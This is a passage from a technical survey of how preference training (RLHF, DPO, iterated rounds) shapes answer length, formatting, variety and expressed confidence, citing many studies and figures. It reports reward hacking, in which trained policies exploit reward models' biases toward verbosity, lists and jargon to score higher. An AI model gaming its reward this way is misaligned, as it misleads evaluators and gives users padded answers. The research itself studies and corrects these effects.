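Over five rounds of training on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, DRIFT kept improving for longer than iterated DPO, where the model writes both answers, and SPIN, which treats a fixed set of good replies as chosen and the model's own answers as rejected. Iterated DPO and SPIN peaked in the first round and then declined. With DRIFT, the model's score on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 48.7 before training to 52.5 in the fourth round, then slipped to 51.2 in the fifth.

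These results fit the explanation that similar answers stall the loop, but they don't establish it. DRIFT's pairs also contain information about what annoyed real users, which the other methods lacked or used differently. Iterated DPO doesn't always decline, either. With a 14-billion-parameter model and about 4,000 pairs, its score rose from 51.8 in the first round to 56.6 in the second. The accompanying proof that DRIFT's training signal doesn't vanish assumes that enough pairs keep a real difference in quality, which is itself in doubt. Once a policy has improved a great deal, its answers will easily beat old replies, and it will learn little from those comparisons.

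If the chosen and rejected answers stay different from round to round, training keeps pushing the model to change. Roe and colleagues drew their rejected answers from the original model in every cycle, so the pairs stayed different, and traits grew until they saturated. Old rejected answers also become less and less like anything the current policy would write. DPO's squeezing effect is strongest for such answers, so a developer who reuses them to avoid stalling may end up with a more sharply peaked policy.

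## Length and layout of answers

Length is the easiest stylistic habit to trace through preference training, because anyone can count the words in the labelled answers and in the trained model's answers. Preference data often favours longer answers slightly, but training on it with either RLHF or DPO can make a model's answers twice as long.

### How a reward model exaggerates length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tracked answer length through each stage of RLHF. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to open-ended questions, and Stack contains technical questions with upvotes as labels. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both of the answers being compared, one of them following an instruction such as "be unhelpful".

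| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length, for answers to the same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

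The WebGPT labels favoured longer answers the least, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores followed length most closely, and its policy's answers more than doubled in length. The size of the length bias in the labels evidently doesn't determine its size in the trained models. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of the test labels correctly, so it had learned little besides length. When Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions during training, most predictions stayed close to undecided. The confident ones mostly favoured the longer answer, even when they were wrong.

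To calculate the last row, the researchers sorted answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. The 2% for WebGPT is unreliable because few answers after PPO were as short as those before it. A run with a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and gave 15%. Stack's share may be higher partly because its SFT answers were already near the length limit.

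They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, so a 78-token answer scored 0.5 and a 156-token answer scored 1. Policies trained on this length score did about as well against the SFT model as policies trained with reward models learned from thousands of preferences. The length-trained policies won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while the others won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models imitating human raters, and they may have favored longer answers themselves.

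### Length in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that it also makes answers longer. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers were slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and lowering β made them even longer.

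A rough calculation shows how a gap of 2.7 tokens could do this. Suppose the lengths of the reference model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with variance s², and each extra token adds a small reward c. Under the Bradley–Terry model, chosen answers are then about cs² tokens longer than rejected ones on average. The best policy multiplies the probability of an answer of length ℓ by exp(cℓ/β), which moves the whole bell curve up by cs²/β. Therefore

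$$\text{increase in average length} \approx \frac{\text{chosen length} - \text{rejected length}}{\beta}$$

For the summaries, this predicts an increase of 5 tokens at β = 0.5, 27 at β = 0.1 and 54 at β = 0.05, the three values that Park and colleagues tried. At β = 0.1, the average would rise from about 37 tokens to 64. RLHF and DPO have the same best policy, so the estimate applies to both. It assumes that an extra token earns the same reward at lengths the raters never saw, which is doubtful.

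DPO may add a push of its own. Its implicit reward is a sum over the tokens of an answer:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_t \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A long answer has more tokens, so tiny changes to many of them can add up to a large margin, and the answer has more influence on each update.

Park and colleagues give a different explanation. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers in the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers the DPO model wrote itself. They conclude that the implicit reward, like an explicit reward model, extrapolates badly to unfamiliar answers.

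Summing the implicit reward over tokens weakens this evidence. When the policy generates an answer, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have higher implicit rewards whenever the policy has moved away from the reference model, even if the raters did not care about length. Some of the correlation could be a by-product of training rather than the cause of the longer answers.

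Their remedy subtracts α times the answer's length from the reward. Repeating DPO's derivation with this reward gives the loss

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-) + \alpha(|y^+| - |y^-|)\big)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which raters chose the shorter answer.

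A larger β also shortens answers, but it limits every other improvement too. Park and colleagues compared penalised runs at a low β with unpenalised runs at β = 0.5 whose answers had the same average length. With GPT-4 as the judge, the penalised models' win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

The penalty also changed how training progressed. In an ordinary DPO run on the dialogue data, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate peaked there and didn't improve again. With the penalty, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs. Much of ordinary DPO's early success may therefore come from the judge's bias toward long answers.

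### Growth over rounds

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the clearest measurement over several rounds in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They ran three rounds of DPO on OpenChat, a 7-billion-parameter model, and reset the reference model each time. The first round used existing answers ranked by GPT-4. In later rounds, the latest policy wrote two answers to each prompt and a reward model picked the better one. One version added a length penalty from the second round on.

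The models were tested on AlpacaEval 2, in which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Preview. The raw win rate is the share of these comparisons that the tested model wins. The length-controlled win rate is a statistical estimate of what that share would be if both answers were equally long.

| Model | Average length, in characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
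| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Round 1, before the penalty | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| Round 2, with penalty | 1,938 | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| Round 3, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Round 3, without penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |

GPT-4 Preview's answers had an average length of 2,049. Liu and colleagues don't state the unit, but *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes AlpacaEval lengths as characters and lists the same figure for GPT-4 Omni. The model without a penalty therefore wrote roughly 900 words per answer, compared with about 350 for GPT-4 Preview.

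The paper's text gives the unpenalised model a length-controlled win rate of 12%, but its results table gives 45.5%. The raw win rate is 12.1 points higher than the table's figure, so the 12% is probably the gap between the two rates. If 45.5% is correct, repeated training improved the model a great deal but also made it very long-winded, whereas a rate of 12% would mean that training had made it worse than it was at the start.

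Repeated rounds scored lower on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, where a single round of DPO scored 22.1% and three rounds scored 18.1% without the penalty and 20.7% with it.

The growth also sped up, from about 700 characters in the first round to 3,500 over the next two. Resetting the reference model lets a preference accumulate, but under the bell-curve calculation an unchanged preference would add the same amount each round. Something else must have changed, and the obvious candidate is that the later pairs contained the policy's own answers.

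An experiment by Shen and colleagues supports this. They ran a single round of DPO on Mistral 7B and changed one factor at a time. Replacing GPT-4's rankings with those of PairRM, a small ranking model, barely changed the average answer length, which went from 1,664 to 1,623 characters. Keeping PairRM but replacing other models' answers with the policy's own raised the average to 2,198.

Chosen and rejected answers are more alike when they come from the policy itself (similarity 0.86) than when they come from other models (0.64). Shen and colleagues suspect that DPO makes excessive updates when it has to separate near-identical answers. Alternatively, when two answers differ in little except length, even a judge only slightly biased toward length may nearly always pick the longer one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

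Answers grew even longer over several rounds, and the paper cites earlier work on self-rewarding models as showing the same problem. Length was generally less of a problem with stronger starting models.

### Lists, jargon and vague answers

A bias towards layout is harder to isolate, because answers with lists are often longer and better organised too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore used GPT-4o to change one feature of an answer at a time. They used 100 questions per feature. For each question, GPT-4o exaggerated the feature in an answer, for instance by adding list formatting, then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

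They showed these pairs to four open reward models and three commercial models acting as judges, and took a majority vote of three people on each pair. The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features (structure, length, jargon, vagueness and flattery), the models' choices differed from the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

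Most of that disagreement was not about lists. People liked structure about as often as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. The gap was much wider for jargon, which reward models preferred 47.5% of the time and people 20.9%. For wordiness, the figures were 60.1% and 33.7%. Reward models and people disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. (The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because the questions needed expert knowledge.)

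The wordiness result applies only to padding, because GPT-4o was told to lengthen the answer and change nothing else. People who dislike padding may still want a longer answer that tells them more.

The labels in the reward models' training data show a similar pattern for lists. When only one answer in a pair had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A policy that overuses lists may therefore reflect its training labels. At a low β, a two-to-one preference can lead the policy to use lists almost every time, even though no rater asked for that, as with the assertive answers about the church. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, and the reward model itself seems to add a good part of the bias.

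Developers can also train layout on purpose. The extra DPO phase for format in *Every FLOP Counts* used pairs of answers with identical reasoning but different formatting. The Ling team applied the loss only to the formatting, so that the model wouldn't learn to avoid sound reasoning because it appeared in a badly formatted answer. Scores rose from 57.1 to 63.7 on questions from China's university entrance exam, and from 80.2 to 80.6 on the MATH benchmark. The team attributes the gains to fewer penalties for formatting errors, so layout can affect a benchmark score even when answers are graded only as right or wrong.

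### When extra length is useful

Long answers aren't necessarily padded. In the WebGPT experiment, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave an average of 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons with the SFT model. PPO with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to reach its target length with more descriptive text. When they removed the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate dropped to 53%.

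Shortening answers seems riskiest in mathematics and code. The Ling team tried DPO with a length penalty and found that it shortened answers without improving overall performance. Ordinary DPO did better, particularly on mathematics and code. They attribute this to the penalty discouraging the long solutions that hard problems need. The team published no figures for this comparison.

The penalised runs by Liu and colleagues gave a similar result. Their score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 73.7 after the first round to 66.4 in the second, when the penalty began. There is no matching score for the unpenalised model, so the extra rounds could also have caused the drop.

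Rewarding or penalizing length could also affect how confident a model sounds. Caveats add words, so a reward for length could encourage hedging, and a length penalty could remove useful warnings along with the padding.

### Comparing the remedies

A *length penalty* is simple and reliably shortens answers in DPO, but it was less reliable in PPO. When Singhal and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score, training failed to raise the reward at all on two of the three datasets. On the third, RLCD, the penalty worked and cut the average length from 94 tokens to 72, but the resulting model won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO model. A fixed penalty also applies equally to a proof and a greeting, even though a proof needs more length.

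*Length-matched pairs* address the bias in the labels. For each difference in length, Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until the longer answer was chosen as often as the shorter one. On Stack, this worked better than any other remedy aimed directly at length. Answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before PPO, and beat the ordinary PPO model's answers in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the new reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, its scores still correlated with length (0.62). Balancing seems to work only if the labels contain something besides length that a reward model can learn.

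Rewritten pairs can also cover jargon and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues added the unwanted feature to rejected answers and trained the reward models to keep preferring the original chosen answers. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together cut the preference for wordy answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, and for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%. When they treated structure the same way, disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the reward models had already matched human taste. They didn't train policies on the corrected reward models, so the effect on a policy's answers is unknown.

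SimPO divides the summed log-probability of an answer's tokens by the answer's length, which stops long answers from gaining an advantage through the sum. This can't remove a preference for length from the labels. Shen and colleagues found that, over repeated rounds, SimPO's answers became much longer than those of the other methods they tested.

*Length-controlled judging* changes the evaluation, not the model. It can considerably raise the win rates of concise models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers averaged 1,488 characters, had a raw win rate of 40.6% and a length-controlled one of 52.4%. A developer who selects models by this measure has less reason to accept longer answers. But the correction covers only length, so a model can still score higher by adding lists if the judge favors them.

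For a general chat model, length-matched or rewritten preference pairs seem the better first choice because they let the model write a long answer when the content justifies it. A length penalty makes more sense over repeated rounds, when answers lengthen fastest, provided the developer checks mathematics and code separately.

All the policies whose answer lengths are reported here date from 2023 and 2024, and the effect may be smaller in current models if stronger models resist it better. In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues still call exploiting surface features, such as verbosity and formatting, the most common form of reward hacking.

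## Variety of answers

Unlike length, variety is a property of a set of answers, so a measurement depends on which set the researcher collects. Many answers to one prompt show whether a user who asks again will get anything new. One answer to each of many prompts shows whether a model writes about everything in the same way. Answers from several models show whether switching models would give the user something different. A model can repeat itself without sounding like other models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Gemma models tend to use the name Elara in stories, while others tend to use Elias.

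### How researchers measure variety

The simplest measure, *distinct n-grams*, is the share of words or short word sequences in a set of answers that are different. It detects repeated wording but can miss repeated ideas. For ideas, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each answer into a vector so that answers with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Embedding distance* is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers. The *Vendi score* converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers:

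$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

where the λ's are the eigenvalues of the matrix of pairwise similarities, divided by the number of answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen completely unrelated ones score 16.

Suppose a prompt asks for a metaphor about time. An embedding model might give a similarity of 0.5 to one answer about a river and another about a thief, and 0.9 to two answers about flowing water.

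| Two answers | Distinct words | Embedding distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Time is a river." "Time is a thief." | 5 of 8 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| "Time is a river." "Hours flow like water." | 8 of 8 | 0.1 | 1.22 |

The second pair has more different words but hardly more than one idea.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, applied measures like these to 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models, sampling 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. The RLHF models gave much less varied answers to the same prompt than the SFT models did. Variety across different prompts fell less, and only on some measures. The RLHF models also performed better on unfamiliar inputs. Because the comparison started from the SFT model, it couldn't measure how much variety SFT had already removed.

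### What each stage removes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and stripped out any reasoning before comparing them. The checkpoints come from three lines of training:

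- **Think** had SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, followed by DPO and RLVR.
- **Instruct** started from the Think model after SFT. It then had further SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, followed by its own DPO and RLVR.
- **RL-Zero** applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no SFT or DPO.

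The Think line lost 62% of the base model's variety, measured by embedding distance, at SFT and another 4% at DPO, then regained 4% at RLVR. The Instruct line lost 38% at SFT, 23% at DPO and 5% at RLVR. The Think line ended with 38% of the original variety and the Instruct line with 34%. The RL-Zero models kept 93% on average, with a median of 94%.

DPO's small effect in the Think line doesn't mean that DPO is harmless, because SFT had left little variety to remove and the chosen and rejected answers were probably both close to the model's most likely answer. The two lines also used different preference pairs, and a GPT model had judged some of Instruct's. The Instruct line's 38% loss of variety is hard to interpret too, because that line started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62%, and then regained 24 points. Nobody knows what the same data would have done to the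 base model directly.

On story prompts, the Think line's answers became more varied in wording but more similar in content. Their distinct n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison of style with a larger model. They had four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo continue human short stories, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, and measured variation using embeddings trained to capture style rather than content. Across the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's style varied 6.03 times as much as the human authors' did. The ratio fell to 0.84 after SFT and 0.49 after DPO, and was 0.52 after RLVR. Among five continuations of the same opening, variance fell to 83% of the base model's after SFT and to 37–43% after DPO and RLVR.

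Putting the two experiments on one scale, with the base model's variety as 100%, gives:

| Model and measure | Lost at SFT | Lost at DPO | DPO's loss as a share of what SFT left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B, meaning, same prompt | 62% | 4% | 11% |
| Instruct 7B, meaning, same prompt | 38% | 23% | 37% |
| OLMo 32B, style, across stories | 86% | 6% | 42% |
| OLMo 32B, style, same opening | 17% | 40–46% | 48–55% |

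Preference training therefore accounts for anywhere from 6% to over 70% of the variety lost by the end of DPO, depending on the model and the measure. The last column varies less. Except in the Think line, DPO removed between a third and just over half of the variety that remained after SFT. This is based on four rows from one family of models, so the share may differ in other models.

The loss of variety after SFT in the fiction experiment also reflects a change of prompt. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the later checkpoints received an instruction in chat format. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) showed in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that a prompt alone can make a base model repetitive. When they asked base Llama 3.1 for metaphors about time with a plain prompt, the images ranged from rubber bands to worms. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of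 the metaphors were about a river.

Under the assistant-style prompt, the Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models also shared their most common metaphors, a shadow for doubt and a bridge for language. Some of the similarity between models evidently predates preference training.

In a separate test, Fortier and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models of two sizes each. After SFT, the answers to most questions already had an average similarity above 0.7. DPO and RLVR raised it only modestly, and largely the same questions still had the most uniform answers. The test had no base model, so it shows that the answers were alike before DPO but not that SFT made them so. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu that found the opposite pattern, in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. Which stage reduces variety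 seems to depend on the training recipe.

### One-sided labels

Comparisons between training stages can't separate the effects of the labels from those of the method, because the data change too. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) controlled the labels. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism, and always labelled the same side as better. SFT, DPO and RLHF all made that side dominant in the models' answers. The effect carried over to topics missing from the training data and to answers in the model's own words. It grew with more training steps, and with a weaker KL penalty in DPO and RLHF.

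Any of these methods can make a model collapse onto one view when the labels are one-sided. The experiment doesn't show which method narrows a model most, because the researchers used different models, GPT-4.1 mini for DPO and Llama 3.1 for RLHF. Real preference data are also rarely this one-sided.

The trained models became worse at giving the other side's answer, even when told to. For Llama, a little extra training on recognising which answer matched which view restored this ability from near zero to over 90%, and the model largely kept its new default. A model can therefore have a narrow default and still give other answers when told to.

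### Do raters prefer familiar text?

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute *mode collapse*, the concentration of a model's answers on one or a few possibilities, to the preference labels. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings, in which both answers had the same correctness score. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The fitted weight for this tendency was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

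If an answer's reward includes α times its log-probability under the reference model, RLHF's best policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{true}(y)/\beta}$$

where r_true is the part of the reward that reflects real quality. Suppose two jokes are equally good and the reference model tells them 60% and 40% of the time. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 2, and the more familiar joke rises to 69%. At β = 0.02 the exponent is 6, and it rises to 92%. Familiarity acts as a tiebreaker, so it matters most where many answers are equally good.

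The fitted weights can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Answers matched on correctness also still differ in other ways. Predictable answers may be clearer, in which case raters were right to prefer them.

More importantly, the explanation doesn't cover SFT, where nobody compares answers, or Olmo's rule-made pairs, where the larger model's answer is automatically preferred. Raters' taste is a plausible cause of some of the loss at the preference stage, but it can't explain the 62% that the Think line lost earlier.

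Zhang and colleagues also found that prompting can bring back some of the variety. Asking for several answers with a probability for each made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as an ordinary request did. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) documents the same gap between describing a distribution and sampling from it. When every option should have been equally likely, over 94% of calls returned the same one. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a model is used can't fix the collapse alone, but the only such change they tested was switching off the model's reasoning, which recovered almost no variety.

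### Does the objective cause it?

According to Karouzos and colleagues, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the target distribution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a single peak by construction. The church example, in which a small β nearly removed the hedge, is a case of this. Even when answers have equal rewards, the policy keeps their relative proportions from the reference model, so a good answer that was rare stays rare.

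The penalty can leave an answer possible but rare. The hedge about the church kept a probability of 2.5% at β = 0.1, so a user who asks ten times will probably never see it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, but it proves only that the best policy gives some probability to every answer that has some under the reference model.

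*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards less varied answers to maximising expected reward, not to the KL penalty, which opposes that pressure. This fits the church example, where the hedge became rarer as the penalty weakened.

RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety without a KL penalty, but it is only an apparent counterexample. Its rewards checked only correctness, so they scored all correct answers equally, and none of them rewarded good stories. Equal scores don't guarantee variety, however. RLVR in the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, perhaps because the model samples its most common correct solution most often, so training reinforces that solution most.

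### Do the SFT examples come from too few teachers?

Karouzos and colleagues suspect that Think lost so much variety during SFT because only two models wrote its examples. They advise developers who care about variety to use more teacher models. This is sensible but untested, because no run changed only the number of teachers. The Instruct line had more sources and still ended with slightly less variety than the Think line.

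Fortier and colleagues tested what SFT examples can teach by adding one metaphor per topic to about a thousand examples and training Llama 3.1 8B on them. When the added metaphor was already the model's favourite, it made up 48–92% of the model's later metaphors. When it was the sixth favourite, it made up 1–12%. The model didn't adopt a deliberately odd metaphor, "Time is a sandwich". They conclude that SFT amplifies existing favourites and doesn't introduce new ones.

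That conclusion is too strong. Five to seven copies of an odd metaphor were enough to teach it, and real SFT sets contain millions of examples, often from the same few teachers. Some clichés do come from later training. Li and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno (2026), who traced recurring names and settings in model-written stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* attributes one open model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

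### Lost variety or lost mistakes?

A model that gets half its answers wrong will look varied, because there are many ways to be wrong. Training could therefore reduce variety just by making wrong answers rarer. Karouzos and colleagues tested this possibility by repeating their measurements on correct answers only. If variety among the correct answers falls nearly as much as variety among all answers, most of the drop is not due to having fewer wrong answers.

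| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 83% |
| Mathematics, three sets | 57–64% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | under 10% |

The objection is therefore mostly right about code but mostly wrong about following instructions. It also makes RL-Zero somewhat less impressive, which solved only 50–61% of GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

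Variety among correct answers is useful because a majority vote over several attempts can filter out errors. On one set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting over 16 attempts raised its score by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model.

Stories and contested questions have no answer key, so this test can't be run on them. A GPT-4.1 mini judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's over 97% of the time, which suggests that much of the lost variety was bad writing. But a judge that favors familiar text would also favor stories that are alike. The Think line's 78% loss of variety on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, is also hard to explain as the removal of mistakes.

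The base OLMo model's style varied six times as much as human authors' style, so much of the variety that SFT removed was probably no loss. DPO then reduced the variety to about half the human level. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also warns that models can be too varied as well as too uniform, depending on the model and the data.

### Stages are not rounds

All of these results compare stages or steps within a single run. Karouzos, Fortier and Li and their colleagues measured models after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, which are different kinds of training. Dierking and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout each run, but the labels stayed fixed, so later checkpoints do not represent new preference rounds.

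Variety should fall further with each round if the developer resets the reference model every time, because that has the same effect as lowering β. There is little direct evidence for this, mainly that the maths agents' solutions quickly became less varied and that the small Pythia policies lost entropy when each round continued from the last.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes simple statistical models trained repeatedly on filtered samples, a distant analogy to repeated preference rounds. When new samples replaced the old ones, the rarest group vanished in runs with 100 or 300 samples and almost vanished with 500. The loss was milder when the old samples stayed in the data. It is not known whether keeping old preference pairs would protect a language model's rarer answers in the same way, but testing this would require little more than sampling answers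 to the same prompts after every round.

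## What a confident answer is, and why raters and reward models favour it

Confidence has no single measure, unlike an answer's length or the variation among sixteen answers. The word "confidence" has at least five senses, and training can raise confidence in one sense while lowering it in another.

### Five senses of confidence

| Sense | Meaning | Confident version in the church example |
|---|---|---|
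| Token confidence | The probability the model gives to the words of its own answer | "1742" has a probability of 0.99 |
| Stated confidence | The confidence the model reports when asked, usually as a number | "Confidence: 9 out of 10" |
| Assertive wording | Phrasing without hedges | "The builders finished it in 1742" |
| Commitment | Giving one answer instead of listing several, abstaining or answering "I don't know" | "1742", where another model might offer "1742 or 1752" |
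| Firmness | Keeping the answer when the user objects without new evidence | Still 1742 after "Are you sure?" |

A model asked when an old building was built might write "Probably 1742" and give each word a probability of 0.99. The wording is hedged, but the model would write the same thing almost every time. This could happen if its training examples opened with "probably" whenever the question was about an old building, however good the evidence.

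Token confidence can also be low when a model gives the same answer in different words. If it splits its probability equally among "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" and "Canberra is the capital", each gets only 0.25, though all four name the same city. Researchers therefore often sample several answers and count how many agree in meaning.

Assertive wording is also different from commitment. "It was either 1742 or 1752, without a doubt" is assertive but doesn't commit to a date, while "My best guess is 1742" commits to one but hedges. A model can also sound sure without being firm. For example, it might assert that the builders finished in 1742, then, when the user objects without offering new evidence, reply just as surely that the user is right and they finished in 1752.

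### Calibration

None of these is a fault in itself. Confidence is a problem when it doesn't match accuracy, and the usual measure of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort answers into M groups of similar confidence and calculate

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where |B_m| is the number of answers in group m, n is the total number, acc is the share of the group that is right, and conf is the group's average confidence.

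Suppose a model gives ten answers with 0.9 confidence and six are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which is also the ECE if there are no other answers. If the model gives ten more answers with 0.6 confidence and six of those are right, the second group has no gap, and the ECE over all twenty is 0.15.

A decisive answer can be well calibrated. If a model states 100 facts without a hedge and 98 are true, its confidence is accurate for readers who take an unhedged statement to mean "almost certain". A model that reports 0.6 confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time has a perfect ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so random confidence scores give 0.5.

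Whether a model commits to an answer also affects its score. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues left abstentions out of the ECE and counted them as zero confidence for AUROC. If the model with ten answers at 0.9 had abstained on three of its four wrong ones, six of the remaining seven would be right, and the gap between confidence and accuracy would shrink from 0.3 to 0.04 even though its confidence in those seven stayed at 0.9.

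Tao and colleagues compared several kinds of confidence in the same models. To score wording, they had people rate from 0 to 100 how confident hedged sentences sounded, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. When GPT-5 mini stated its confidence as a number, that number was better calibrated than its wording on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions (an ECE of 0.29 against 0.48). On NQ-Open, which is easier, the wording was better calibrated (0.25 against 0.32). For gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, stated numbers on SimpleQA separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well (an AUROC of 0.73), while wording did slightly worse than guessing (0.47).

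A model might still use "probably" consistently, but with its own meaning. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), Liu and Cohan tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by the share of newly sampled answers that did not contradict it, then averaged this for each hedge. With GPT-5, the average for a hedge was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. A reader who learned how much confidence "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers to one kind of question could not rely on that for other kinds.

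### What human raters reward

The labels in the church example favoured the assertive answer 60 to 40. Real raters also seem to prefer assertive answers, partly because assertive wording makes errors harder to notice.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers rated the outputs' quality, a second marked errors and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves for each type of error. Compared with the researchers, crowdworkers missed factual errors, and they missed more of them in assertive outputs than in cautious ones. They even marked more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. (The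 cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.)

Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, but raters may have described an answer as assertive because they thought it was good. The hidden instructions are better evidence because the researchers deliberately varied the tone, and the cautious outputs got the lowest quality ratings. The error check is the weak point because the researchers who served as experts also designed the study.

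Raters also seem to reward commitment. In a separate test on 900 outputs, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's quality rating more than any other type of error. Factual errors, which are harder to spot, had a much smaller effect.

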